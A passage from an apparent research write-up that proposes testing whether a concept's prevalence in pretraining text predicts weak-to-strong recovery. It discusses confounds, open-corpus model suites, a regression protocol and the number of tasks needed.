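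Weak labels can overcome such an advantage if there are enough of them. Suppose an ideal reasoner initially considers common belief 1,000 times more likely than truth to be the intended concept, and knows that the labels follow the intended concept on 60% of the disputed claims. If 120 of the 200 labels match the truth, the evidence favours truth by a factor of (0.6/0.4)⁴⁰, or about 11 million, which easily outweighs the initial preference. With only 10 disputed claims and 6 labels that match the truth, the factor is about 2. Finetuning doesn't work exactly like this, but the example suggests that prevalence should matter most when labels are scarce or the disputed ones are almost evenly split.

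Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's answer to every question, stated as somebody's opinion. The strong model could then match the weak labels perfectly by repeating that opinion, and average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The strong model had the same knowledge of each task as before, so a salient concept is not enough for good recovery when a rival concept fits the labels better. This case is extreme, because the opinion matched every label and appeared in the prompt.

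There is also evidence that models don't always choose the misconception. Wen and colleagues tested their method, which uses no outside labels, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common false answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 90.9% with this method and 92.0% when trained on correct labels. An older method based only on logical consistency scored 63%, perhaps because many features other than truth can divide answers consistently. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the newer method did moderately worse than training on correct labels, so whether a model favors true answers may depend on its size.

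The test favoured the concept of truth by naming it in the prompt, which asked whether each claim was true or false. Labels such as 0 and 1 would give no such hint. Wen and colleagues also could not check whether the model had seen the questions in pretraining, because Llama's corpus isn't public.

In a test on identifying bloggers' gender, the label-free method reached about 80%, as good as training on correct labels. The model did much worse when researchers gave it 48 examples labelled by people. Those labels were only 53.8% accurate, so they would have been a poor guide to any concept. But people may also have relied on stereotypes about how men and women write, in which case the model could have learned the stereotypes instead of the real differences. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

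A study of the second premise therefore needs to measure both the intended concept and its main rival. For a truth task, researchers could find claims where truth and common belief disagree, and check how often the supervisor is right about them. They could then compare how well probes for each concept work on those claims. The corpus count also needs to separate the two concepts, because pages that repeat the 10% myth and pages that debunk it both mention brains but support different concepts.

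## Task difficulty and label quality as confounds

Prevalence and recovery could rise together across tasks even if neither affects the other. For example, people may write more about things that are easy to judge, and students may recover more of the gap on easy tasks regardless of how often the concept appears in the strong model's pretraining text. A researcher who finds a correlation therefore has to separate factors that could produce it without any effect of prevalence from factors through which prevalence might affect recovery.

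### What affects what

A causal diagram helps with this. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. The main arrows here are:

- prevalence → salience → recovery
- prevalence → accuracy and error pattern of the weak labels → recovery
- task difficulty → prevalence
- task difficulty → accuracy of the weak labels
- task difficulty → recovery
- popularity of the subject → prevalence
- popularity of the subject → contamination → recovery

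Task difficulty and popularity both affect how often a concept appears in pretraining text. Far more people write about whether they liked a film than about how to settle a complicated tax dispute, and popular subjects attract both ordinary text and copies of test questions. A study should adjust for these confounds by comparing tasks that are equally difficult and equally free of leaked questions. Choosing at random how much text about each concept goes into the corpus would prevent difficulty, popularity or anything else from affecting prevalence.

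Prevalence affects recovery through salience and the quality of the weak labels, so adjusting for either hides part of the effect. Suppose that making a concept ten times more common raises recovery by 0.10, of which 0.06 comes from greater salience and 0.04 from better weak labels. Adjusting for label quality in a regression would reduce the estimated effect to 0.06. Adjusting for salience as well would reduce it to zero, even though prevalence caused the entire increase.

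The accuracy of the weak labels is hard to control for because it depends on both prevalence and difficulty. Suppose a supervisor scores 70% on two tasks, one about a common concept and one about a rare concept. Its training data included more text about the common concept, so the equal scores suggest that the common-concept task is probably harder in some other way. Comparing tasks with equal weak accuracy therefore tends to match hard tasks about common concepts with easy tasks about rare ones. If difficulty lowers recovery, prevalence will then seem to lower it too, even if prevalence has no effect. Good measures of difficulty would reduce this bias, but weak accuracy is also part of the recovery formula, which causes separate problems.

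The main analysis should not control for weak accuracy, so that it estimates the total effect of prevalence, which a developer needs to predict recovery. To measure how much of the effect comes from the strong model's own pretraining, researchers would have to give every task weak labels with the same accuracy and error pattern.

### Measuring difficulty without measuring prevalence

Task difficulty means how hard a task is to learn from correct labels, for reasons other than the concept's prevalence. The usual measures don't separate difficulty from prevalence. Strong-ceiling accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty because pretraining on a common concept can raise it and it is part of the recovery formula.

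The number of correctly labelled examples a model needs to learn a task is also a flawed measure of difficulty, because it depends partly on pretraining. *Discrepancies are Virtue* cites earlier evidence that good pretraining reduces the number of dimensions in which finetuning has to search for a solution. A task with fewer relevant dimensions takes fewer examples to learn, so it may look easy just because the pretraining text contained a lot about it. Burns and colleagues rated the difficulty of individual questions by the smallest model that reliably answered them after training on correct labels, and this measure also depends on those models' pretraining text.

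Human difficulty ratings don't depend on any model's corpus. For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used ratings from a website that treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. Most language datasets have no such ratings, so they had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier, over many random pairs. They compared its ratings with human ratings, where these existed, and with weak models' confidence. The measures agreed better on reasoning tasks such as maths problems than on some other language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, though the extra context may make them easier for a small model. People also find familiar subjects easier, so even human ratings probably reflect prevalence to some extent.

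Difficulty can limit what a student learns even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues finetuned models only on easy chess puzzles and found that they did about as well on hard puzzles as before finetuning, or slightly worse. A weak supervisor usually labels easy examples most reliably. A task with mostly hard examples could therefore have low recovery no matter how common its concept is in pretraining text.

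This could produce the whole correlation between prevalence and recovery. In the following invented set of 20 tasks, recovery depends only on difficulty:

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 tasks, recovery 0.7 | 2 tasks, recovery 0.7 |
| Hard | 2 tasks, recovery 0.3 | 8 tasks, recovery 0.3 |
| Average recovery | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Prevalence and recovery have a correlation of 0.6, which would look convincing in a published study. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong in only about one study in 200. Comparing easy tasks only with easy tasks and hard tasks only with hard ones removes the difference in recovery between common and rare concepts, but only if the difficulty ratings are right. If one task in five is misclassified, the adjustment removes only a quarter of this false effect, reducing the average difference from 0.24 to about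 0.18.

A test should therefore measure difficulty in at least two ways. These could be the error rate of people who have had the rule explained to them, which reduces the advantage of familiarity, and the accuracy of a simple classifier that has had no pretraining and uses only which words a text contains. Researchers should also deliberately include easy tasks about rare concepts and hard tasks about common ones, since these help distinguish the effect of frequency from that of difficulty.

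### Labels with the same accuracy

Label quality includes both the accuracy of the weak labels and the pattern of their errors. Suppose two supervisors label the same film reviews, and each gets 75% right. One makes random mistakes. The other labels every short review positive and every long one negative, which usually works because negative reviews in this collection tend to be longer.

A student that judges every review correctly will agree with 75% of either set of labels. If the errors are random, no rule can do better on new reviews, so finetuning pushes the student towards judging correctly. If the errors come from the length rule, a student that only checks length will agree with every label, so finetuning pushes the student towards that rule instead. With enough training, recovery would approach 1 with the random errors and 0 with the length rule.

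Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on science questions, using linear classifiers trained on the activations of a mid-sized model. Each supervisor had access to only some of the activations while the student had access to all of them, so the student could copy its supervisor exactly. The students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of one supervisor's labels. The students came close to that supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that they averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

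On several of the language datasets, they also flipped enough correct labels to match a real supervisor's error rate, but varied which examples they chose: random ones, the longest, the shortest, those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right most confidently. Recovery varied widely even though all the label sets were equally accurate. Students quickly learned the errors on the longest examples, whereas with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

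Weak accuracy also explains little of the variation in some results with real supervisors. The weaker supervisor that Lang and colleagues used was 65% to 67% accurate on all three of their datasets, but recovery ranged from 0.04 to 0.46. Two of the datasets also had almost identical ceilings, at 89.9% and 89.7%, yet recovery was more than five times as high on one as on the other. The datasets may have differed in the supervisor's error patterns, in the prevalence of the concepts, or in both.

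Prevalence might affect recovery by changing the pattern of the supervisor's errors. A supervisor whose pretraining text rarely mentioned a concept may rely on a cue such as length, while one that has partly learned the concept may make more scattered mistakes. Researchers could measure how systematic the errors are by training a small classifier to predict which examples the supervisor gets wrong. More accurate predictions on new examples would indicate more systematic errors.

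A study could hold label quality fixed by using synthetic labels with the same accuracy and the same mixture of random and length-based errors on every task. Purely random errors would be a bad choice because students might remove nearly all of them on every task, leaving no variation in recovery to explain.

### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

Several other explanations of recovery don't involve pretraining text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* attributes recovery to overlap density, the share of the student's training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use.

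In film reviews, the easy pattern might be words such as "dreadful" and the hard one might be sarcasm. The supervisor will usually label a sarcastic review correctly if it also contains "dreadful", and the student can learn from these reviews what sarcasm looks like. It can then classify sarcastic reviews that contain no such word, which the supervisor labels no better than chance. If 200 of 10,000 training reviews contain both patterns, the student has only 200 useful examples of sarcasm.

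To find overlapping examples in real data, the researchers first set aside examples on which the supervisor had low confidence, assuming that these contained only the hard pattern. From the rest, they chose the examples whose features most resembled the ones set aside. They then trained students on 19 language datasets, varying the share of overlapping examples from 0% to 100%. Student accuracy generally rose with the share. But on datasets with few overlapping examples, a high share meant a small training set, and students could perform worse than their supervisors.

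This supports the explanation, but the experiment probably changed label accuracy too. The overlapping examples replaced some that the supervisor was unsure about and had presumably labelled less accurately. Overlap also depends partly on pretraining, because a strong model can use a hard pattern only if it can recognise it.

Unlike the prevalence hypothesis, this explanation predicts that recovery will change if researchers select different training examples for the same concept and models. The largest gains should be on test items with only the hard pattern. A study could build two training sets for each task, one with many overlapping examples and one with few, and match them for size and label accuracy. If recovery varied as much between two sets for the same task as it did between tasks, prevalence could not be the main explanation.

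### Differences between the supervisor and the student

A supervisor may help most when it knows things that the strong model does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested this by measuring how similar the two models were before the strong model learned from the weak labels. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

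similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The researchers used a version of this formula that uses the models' probabilities as well as their final answers.

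Across 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, the correlation between similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, far stronger than anything yet reported for prevalence. It shrank to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains, but only about 12% of the variation that remains after the adjustment.

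The gain also differs from recovery because it measures the student's improvement over its own earlier accuracy. On average, students rose from 75.1% to 82.5% while their supervisors scored 79.2%, so more than half of the gain only brought them level with their supervisors. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models, so the 180 training runs provide little more information about differences between tasks than 15 independent observations would.

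High prevalence could reduce recovery by making the two models more similar. If both were trained on a lot of text about a concept, they may make the same errors, and the supervisor's labels would then add less information. Researchers could separate the effects of similarity and prevalence by comparing equally accurate supervisors from different model families, which would vary similarity while keeping the concept's prevalence in the strong model's corpus fixed. A study across tasks should record similarity before training but include it only in a secondary analysis, since prevalence may affect recovery through similarity.

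*Discrepancies are Virtue* explains mathematically why differences between the supervisor and the student help, even when both models can do the task well. Suppose the task is to identify a car's make from a photo, and the supervisor uses the car's shape while the student uses the logo. Noise in the supervisor's training labels distorts what it learns about shapes, but the resulting mistakes are unrelated to logos, so they act like random noise that the student can average out.

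In the theory, the supervisor uses *w* dimensions of its features, the student uses *s*, and *o* measures how far the two sets overlap. If the supervisor had plenty of training data and the student learns from *N* weak labels, the student inherits approximately this share of the error that label noise caused in the supervisor:

[o + (s/N) × (w − o)] / w

With *w* = 200, *s* = 100 and *N* = 1,000, the share is about 15% when the overlap is 10 and about 50% when it is 90. Adding weak labels reduces only the error outside the overlap.

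The researchers tested the theory on several tasks, including estimating people's ages from photos of their faces, with one student and five supervisors. Recovery tended to be higher when the features overlapped less. It also rose when the researchers added random noise to the training labels, which the prevalence hypothesis does not predict. A dataset could therefore have high recovery because its human annotators were careless. The supervisor would learn some of their random mistakes, and the student would remove them.

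However, the theory assumes that both models can represent the task almost perfectly and that label noise causes most of the error. It is of little use for concepts that the strong model barely learned, where prevalence should matter most. A study should estimate annotation noise for each task, for instance from how often annotators disagree. It should also keep the number of labelled examples and the number of weakly labelled examples constant across tasks, because both affect recovery.

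### Shortcuts in the data

Some supervisors learn an accidental pattern instead of the concept. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied image datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label. In one, the background matches the type of bird, with a few exceptions. They varied the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data and, separately, in the images it labelled for the student.

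In their theory, the student's advantage over the supervisor tends to shrink with the square of the difference between those two shares, and it can vanish even with unlimited weak labels. For example, in the experiments on four image datasets, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced its gain when exceptions made up 5% or less of the supervisor's training data. This is surprising because balanced data would normally be the obvious remedy for a shortcut.

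If this explanation is right, recovery should change with the mismatch between the supervisor's and the student's training data, even when the concept and its prevalence stay the same. It probably explains little of the variation in the original language experiments, because Burns and colleagues split each dataset into halves that should have contained similar shares of exceptions. The risk is greater in studies that train the supervisor on one source and the student on another. Randomly splitting a single dataset avoids most of the problem, and researchers can report separate results for examples where an obvious shortcut, such as text length, gives the wrong answer.

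### Leaked test questions

Contamination means that the pretraining corpus contains test items or near copies of them. A copied test question may let the model answer from memory without using the concept. The pretraining leakage that worried Burns and colleagues is broader, and much of it is text that prevalence is supposed to measure.

Suppose that without contamination the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, so recovery is 12/20 = 0.6. Now suppose 30% of the questions leaked and the large model memorized their answers, so the student and the ceiling model get all of them right. If their accuracy on the other questions is unchanged, the student scores 0.7 × 72 + 30 = 80.4% and the ceiling is 86%. If the supervisor is too small to memorize any answers and stays at 60%, recovery rises to 20.4/26 = 0.78, although the weak labels are no more effective than before.

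If the supervisor has also memorized the answers, it scores 72% and recovery is 0.6 again, so the distortion depends on how much more the large model has memorized than the supervisor. Contamination could also reduce recovery if wrong weak labels train the student not to use memorized answers while the ceiling model still uses them.

Leaked questions may also increase the prevalence count, because each copy with its answer looks like a demonstration of the task. Prevalence and recovery could then be correlated just because the same leaked questions raise both.

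Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to check 24 benchmarks, with up to 1,000 test items from each. They divided every item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and classified it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of contaminated items for some of the benchmarks in the Pile, in DCLM-baseline (a filtered collection of web text up to 2022) and in one web crawl from January 2025:

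| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

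In DCLM-baseline, about 83% of the contaminated items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. The SQuAD figure is weak evidence that the benchmark was copied, because for reading tasks the researchers searched for the passage, not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so they would appear in most web corpora even if nobody had copied the benchmark.

Science questions have much higher contamination rates than questions about social situations, and people also write a lot about school science. A study that ignored contamination might therefore mistake the effect of memorised answers for an effect of prevalence. Contamination rates also vary so much between corpora that researchers need to check the corpus their models were trained on. Even then, a search for exact matches gives only a minimum rate.

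Researchers should remove contaminated items from the test set and exclude their copies from the prevalence count. They should also screen the student's finetuning examples, because a student that has memorized the correct answers may be less likely to learn the wrong weak labels. Comparing recovery on contaminated and clean items would show how much contamination affects the results, provided the two groups are equally difficult. The safest option is to write new test questions after the corpus has been collected, using the same question format and quality checks for common and rare concepts.

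## A test across existing tasks and open corpora

Using existing models is the least resource-intensive way to test the prevalence hypothesis. Researchers would choose several dozen tasks, count how often each task's concept appears in the pretraining corpus, measure recovery, and check whether recovery rises with frequency among equally difficult tasks.

### Models with searchable corpora

The supervisor and student should both come from a model family whose pretraining text anyone can search. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the most convenient. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists versions with about 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and infini-gram has an index of the main training mix. The 1-billion-parameter model could supervise the 13-billion-parameter one.

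Olmo 3 is newer, and Ai2 (2025) has released its full corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes open data and checkpoints for every stage of training. But without a public infini-gram index, researchers would have to either build one, which would take up about 41 terabytes, or classify a random sample of passages.

EleutherAI's Pythia models have an open corpus too, but they are old and weak. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), the largest Pythia model scores around chance on the MMLU exam questions. If the strong ceiling is close to chance, there is no gap to recover. Olmicro is Ai2's modern replacement, a suite of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and open training data.

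The test needs model pairs with open corpora, even if the developer has released the models themselves. Ai2 notes that researchers often get only a model's final weights. That was the case in EleutherAI's replication, which used Qwen and Llama models. A researcher could count concepts in another corpus instead, but if half the variation in those counts is random error, the estimated effect of prevalence will be about half its true size. Finding no effect could then mean that prevalence doesn't matter or that the researcher searched the wrong text. The researcher also couldn't check the real corpus for leaked test questions.

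Researchers also can't rely on recovery figures collected from published papers, because recovery depends too much on the choice of models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), GPT-2 supervised several students with plain finetuning. Average recovery was 30% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The test should therefore use the same supervisor and student for every task.

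### The protocol

1. Choose the tasks, the models, the counting rule and the analysis, and publish them before training anything.
2. Count each concept. The people who count should not see any recovery scores.
3. Rate each task's difficulty and remove leaked questions from the test sets.
4. For each task, train a weak supervisor, a strong student and a strong ceiling model, with the same method, stopping rule and numbers of examples throughout. Repeat all three with several random seeds.
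5. Average the scores over seeds, calculate recovery and fit the regression below.

Fixing the counting rule in advance matters because many rules are reasonable. If a researcher tries five independent rules and none has any real connection to recovery, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Real counting rules overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. New search tools add more rules to choose from. *InfiniSearch* (2026), for example, expands a query with related keywords and has searched a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, and each way of expanding the query would give a different count.

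The regression is

recovery_i = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(1 + n_i) + β₂D_i + β₃L_i + e_i

where *i* stands for one task:

- *n_i* is the concept's count in the corpus. β₁ is the slope to be tested, and it is roughly the change in recovery when a concept becomes ten times as common.
- *D_i* is task difficulty. A study with two measures of difficulty would give each its own coefficient.
- *L_i* is label quality, including both the accuracy of the weak labels and how systematic their errors are.
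- β₀ is the expected recovery when all the other terms are zero.
- *e_i* is everything else that makes recovery on the task higher or lower than expected.

If β₁ is 0.10, a concept with 100,000 occurrences should have recovery 0.20 higher than an equally difficult one with 1,000. Tasks with larger gaps between supervisor and ceiling should get more weight.

Researchers should fit the equation twice. The main fit leaves out *L* to estimate the total effect of prevalence, and the second includes *L* to give a rough idea of how much of the slope depends on the labels. Measuring *L* on the student's training examples instead of the test questions prevents a lucky test score for the supervisor from creating a false link between *L* and recovery.

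Extra seeds are less useful than extra tasks. Suppose recovery varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.18 for reasons unrelated to prevalence, and random variation in training has a standard deviation of 0.09. The combined standard deviation is √(0.18² + 0.09²) = 0.20. Averaging five seeds lowers it only to 0.18, which improves the estimate of the slope about as much as adding 19% more tasks would. Three seeds are probably enough, and with three, a study of 40 tasks would need 360 finetuning runs.

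### Choosing capability and safety tasks

The sample should include capability tasks, such as science questions and finding errors in code, and safety tasks, such as recognising dangerous requests and misleading answers. Each group needs common and rare concepts at every level of difficulty. If all the safety tasks were hard and involved rare concepts, the test could not separate the effect of safety from the effects of rarity and difficulty.

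Two studies of safety tasks show that usable recovery figures can be hard to obtain. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025), GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium on a safety task, recognising unsafe prompts. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so recovery was 0.18. Combining the votes of several supervisors raised the student's score to 0.754, but recovery fell to 0.17 because the supervisors' score rose too.

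In the toxicity task, the models continued a piece of text and an automatic tool rated how toxic the result was. The average rating was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report a recovery of 0.373, but their formula gives (0.222 − 0.259)/(0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63. The 0.373 is the share of the gap that remained. In the legal reasoning task, the models judged whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Ye and colleagues show the student's improvement on this task in a chart but don't give the scores.

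Recovery was over three times as high for toxicity as for safety. Two tasks are too few to show whether this is because the web contains more rude text than dangerous requests, and OpenAI never released GPT-2's training corpus. A model could also partly succeed on the safety task by recognising ChatGPT's style, because the researchers asked ChatGPT to write some safe prompts when the existing datasets had too few.

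Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, used Pythia models, so researchers could search the corpus. A model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million. They measured four properties:

- fairness, from how much more often a model predicted a high income for one sex than for the other
- accuracy on text in unusual styles, such as reviews with Shakespearean wording
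- accuracy on text that someone had altered to fool the model
- privacy, from how much of a set of private emails an attacker could extract

They trained the models in three ways: normally, with an extra term that rewards the property added only to the supervisor's training, and with that term added to both models' training. They counted a property as transferring if the student did better than the supervisor and the ceiling did better still.

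| Property | Normal training | Extra term in supervisor | Extra term in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Unusual styles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

With the extra term in the supervisor only, the supervisor reached 72% accuracy on unusual styles and the student reached 75%. On altered text, the extra term raised the supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78%, and the student no longer beat it. The result for altered text with both terms also disappeared when a 70-million-parameter model was the supervisor, so whether the result appears at all can depend on the supervisor-student pair.

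Some safety properties, such as privacy, don't belong in the regression. The extraction rate with both terms was 14% for the supervisor and 26% for the student, and the ceiling was no more private than the supervisor. Larger models memorise more, so on this measure the strong model had no advantage for the weak labels to elicit, and the recovery formula is not meaningful here. Pawelczyk and colleagues reported trends instead of recovery for all four properties. Fairness is also a poor choice, because it depends on how a model's predictions differ between two groups in census data, and it is not obvious what a researcher would count in the corpus.

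The best safety tasks for this test are therefore ones where people can agree on a correct label for each item and the strong model clearly outperforms the supervisor after training on correct labels. This excludes some important parts of safety, but recovery has no clear meaning for them.

### How many tasks the test needs

Burns and colleagues used 22 language tasks, which is too few unless the relationship is strong. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of tasks required is approximately

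N = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/z]², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Here *r* is the true correlation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the correlation. If *r* is 0.5, *z* is 0.549 and N is about 29.

| True correlation | Tasks needed | Chance of detecting it with 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 47 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 67% |
| 0.57 | 22 | 81% |
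| 0.7 | 13 | 97% |

With only 22 tasks, a positive correlation must exceed about 0.42 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, any significant positive result will therefore exaggerate it by at least 40%.

Measurement error further increases the number of tasks needed. If 80% of the variation in measured recovery and 70% of the variation in measured prevalence are real, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.37. Detecting that takes about 54 tasks instead of 29.

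Controls also increase the number of tasks the study needs. The formula adds only about one task per control, but controlling for difficulty can require many more because difficulty and prevalence overlap. If difficulty accounts for half the variation in log prevalence, only the other half helps to estimate the slope, so the study needs twice as many tasks for the same precision. The increase is smaller if difficulty also explains much of the variation in recovery.

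Forty tasks are a realistic minimum, and 80 would be much better. The tasks must be reasonably independent. Five subsets of one ethics dataset share their authors, format and annotators, so they add much less information than five unrelated datasets.

### Why checkpoints of one model do not help

Yao and colleagues measured weak-to-strong performance at 154 checkpoints of one Pythia model. Doing the same for 22 tasks would produce 3,388 recovery scores, but it would add almost no information about prevalence, so it would do little to make up for the shortage of tasks.

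Developers shuffle a corpus before training, and EleutherAI distributes the shuffled version of Pythia's corpus. A concept that makes up a certain share of the text therefore makes up nearly the same share of any large part of it. If *p_i* is the concept's rate per token and *T* is the number of tokens so far, the count is about *p_i* × *T*, and

log₁₀ n = log₁₀ p_i + log₁₀ T

The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens. Here are the expected counts for two invented concepts:

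| Tokens so far | Rare concept (1 in 100 million tokens) | Common concept (1 in 1 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30 | 3,000 |
| 30 billion | 300 | 30,000 |
| 300 billion | 3,000 | 300,000 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds 1 to the logarithm of both counts. If recovery also improves, the cause could be the extra examples of the concept or anything else the model has learned, such as better grammar.

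A regression would need a separate constant for each task, to allow for difficulty, and one for each checkpoint, to allow for general progress:

recovery = task constant + checkpoint constant + β log₁₀ n

No amount of data can determine β in this equation, because every value fits equally well. If we increase β by 0.1, we can subtract 0.1 × log₁₀ *p_i* from each task's constant and 0.1 × log₁₀ *T* from each checkpoint's constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

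Leaving out the checkpoint constants would give an estimate of β, but it would include the benefit of all further training. Without the task constants, β would depend on comparisons between the same 22 tasks as before. Random variation in the order of the text is too small to help. If a concept is expected to appear 300 times, its actual count will typically differ by about 17, which changes the logarithm by only 0.025.

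There are two partial exceptions. The first is that if recovery jumps once a concept passes some threshold number of occurrences, it should jump earlier for common concepts. At a threshold of 3,000 occurrences, the common concept in the table would reach it after 3 billion tokens and the rare one after 300 billion. This prediction is useful to check, but the check still compares different tasks, and students may also learn easy tasks earlier.

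The other exception is a change in the mix of text. After the main stage, Ai2 trained each Olmicro model on 100 billion tokens of selected text. For the smallest model, which had 423 billion main-stage tokens, a concept ten times as common in the selected text as in the main stage would end up with 3.4 times its earlier count. For the largest, which had 5.07 trillion, the count would rise by only 20%. The selected text also differs in quality and comes late in training, so its effect may not depend on the count alone.

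### The same tasks on models with different corpora

A better design compares models that learned from different corpora. Each task then serves as its own control, because film reviews are no harder to judge when the model has trained on another collection of text. For two corpora, A and B, the equation is

change in recovery_i = c + β × (log₁₀ n_i in B − log₁₀ n_i in A) + error_i

The constant *c* is the average effect of switching corpora on all tasks. Suppose corpus B is corpus A without Reddit, a discussion site where people often argue about whether someone's excuse is good enough. Examples of judging excuses become ten times rarer, while science facts stay as common as before. If recovery falls by 0.15 on excuses and 0.05 on science questions, the 0.05 is probably the general effect of removing Reddit. The remaining 0.10 is the estimate of β.

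Every student can learn from the same labels, produced by a single supervisor. Differences in label quality then can't explain differences in recovery, which a comparison across tasks can never rule out completely. This design measures only the effect of the strong model's pretraining. Training a separate supervisor on each corpus would measure the total effect.

The largest suite for such a test comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether small experiments can show which corpus will produce the best larger model. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds per combination. They released all 1,050 models and the corpora.

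Some of the corpora are well suited to testing prevalence. Dolma 1.7 has versions without Reddit, without code, without mathematics and code, and without Flan, a collection of solved language tasks. Three other corpora mix Dolma with DCLM-baseline, which makes up 25%, 50% or 75% of the mixture. If a concept occurs 4 times per million tokens in DCLM and once in Dolma, the two originals and the three mixtures contain it 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4 times per million. If prevalence predicts recovery, recovery should change in the same order. The version without Flan needs more care, because Flan may contain the datasets that the researchers use as tasks.

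Counts from a full corpus need scaling down because the models trained on at most 100 billion tokens, while Dolma 1.7 has 2.3 trillion. A concept that occurs 1,000 times in Dolma would appear only about 43 times in the largest models' training data. Infini-gram can search the main corpora, but researchers would have to search the filtered versions themselves.

The main limitation is that models with 1 billion parameters may be too small to show much recovery on difficult tasks. Magnusson and colleagues found that their models did little better than a trivial baseline on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Only the 1-billion-parameter models have three complete training runs, because the extra runs for smaller sizes stopped after 25% of the planned computation. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs could be as high as 2 points.

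This much noise makes recovery hard to measure. With a fixed supervisor, a 10-point gap and a recovery of 0.5, if the student and the ceiling each vary independently by 2 points, recovery has a standard error of 0.22 for one run and 0.13 for the average of three. The difference between two such averages, one for each corpus, has a standard error of 0.18. If the change in log prevalence has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 22 tasks, meaning that counts typically change by a factor of two, the standard error of β is about 0.13, which is too large to detect a true slope of 0.10.

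Using all 25 corpora could reduce the standard error to about 0.03, which would be enough. This would take 3,300 finetuning runs, but they would need much less compute than the 820,000 GPU hours the suite's experiments required. The real error would be larger, because many of the corpora are variants of each other and their results will tend to be correlated. Researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and whole corpora, not individual scores.

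Pythia's largest models took almost 30 times as much computation to train as DataDecide's, and EleutherAI trained each size on both the original Pile and a version without duplicates. The version without duplicates has only 207 billion tokens, so training went through it about one and a half times. As a result, concepts in text that had no duplicates appeared only 1.45 times as often as in the original run, while concepts in heavily duplicated text appeared less often, so comparing the two runs mostly tests whether repeated copies matter.

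*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes just over 1,000 small training runs by the Marin project. Each used a different mixture of 200 groups of text, sorted by 40 topics and five levels of quality. These runs are closer to what the test needs because topic and quality vary separately. The project has published a dataset of the runs, but measuring recovery requires the trained models as well as their benchmark scores.

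Comparing corpora doesn't remove every confound. A filter that favours educational pages increases the amount of text about science and improves the explanations in that text. The constant *c* accounts for a general improvement in text quality, but not for one that is larger for science than for other subjects.

### Adding salience

A positive slope would show that prevalence predicts recovery without showing why. Mediation analysis splits the slope into a part that passes through salience and a part that doesn't. Researchers would train a linear probe on the strong model before finetuning, convert its accuracy into a salience score *S*, and fit two equations:

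S = a₀ + a × log prevalence + controls

recovery = b₀ + b × S + d × log prevalence + controls

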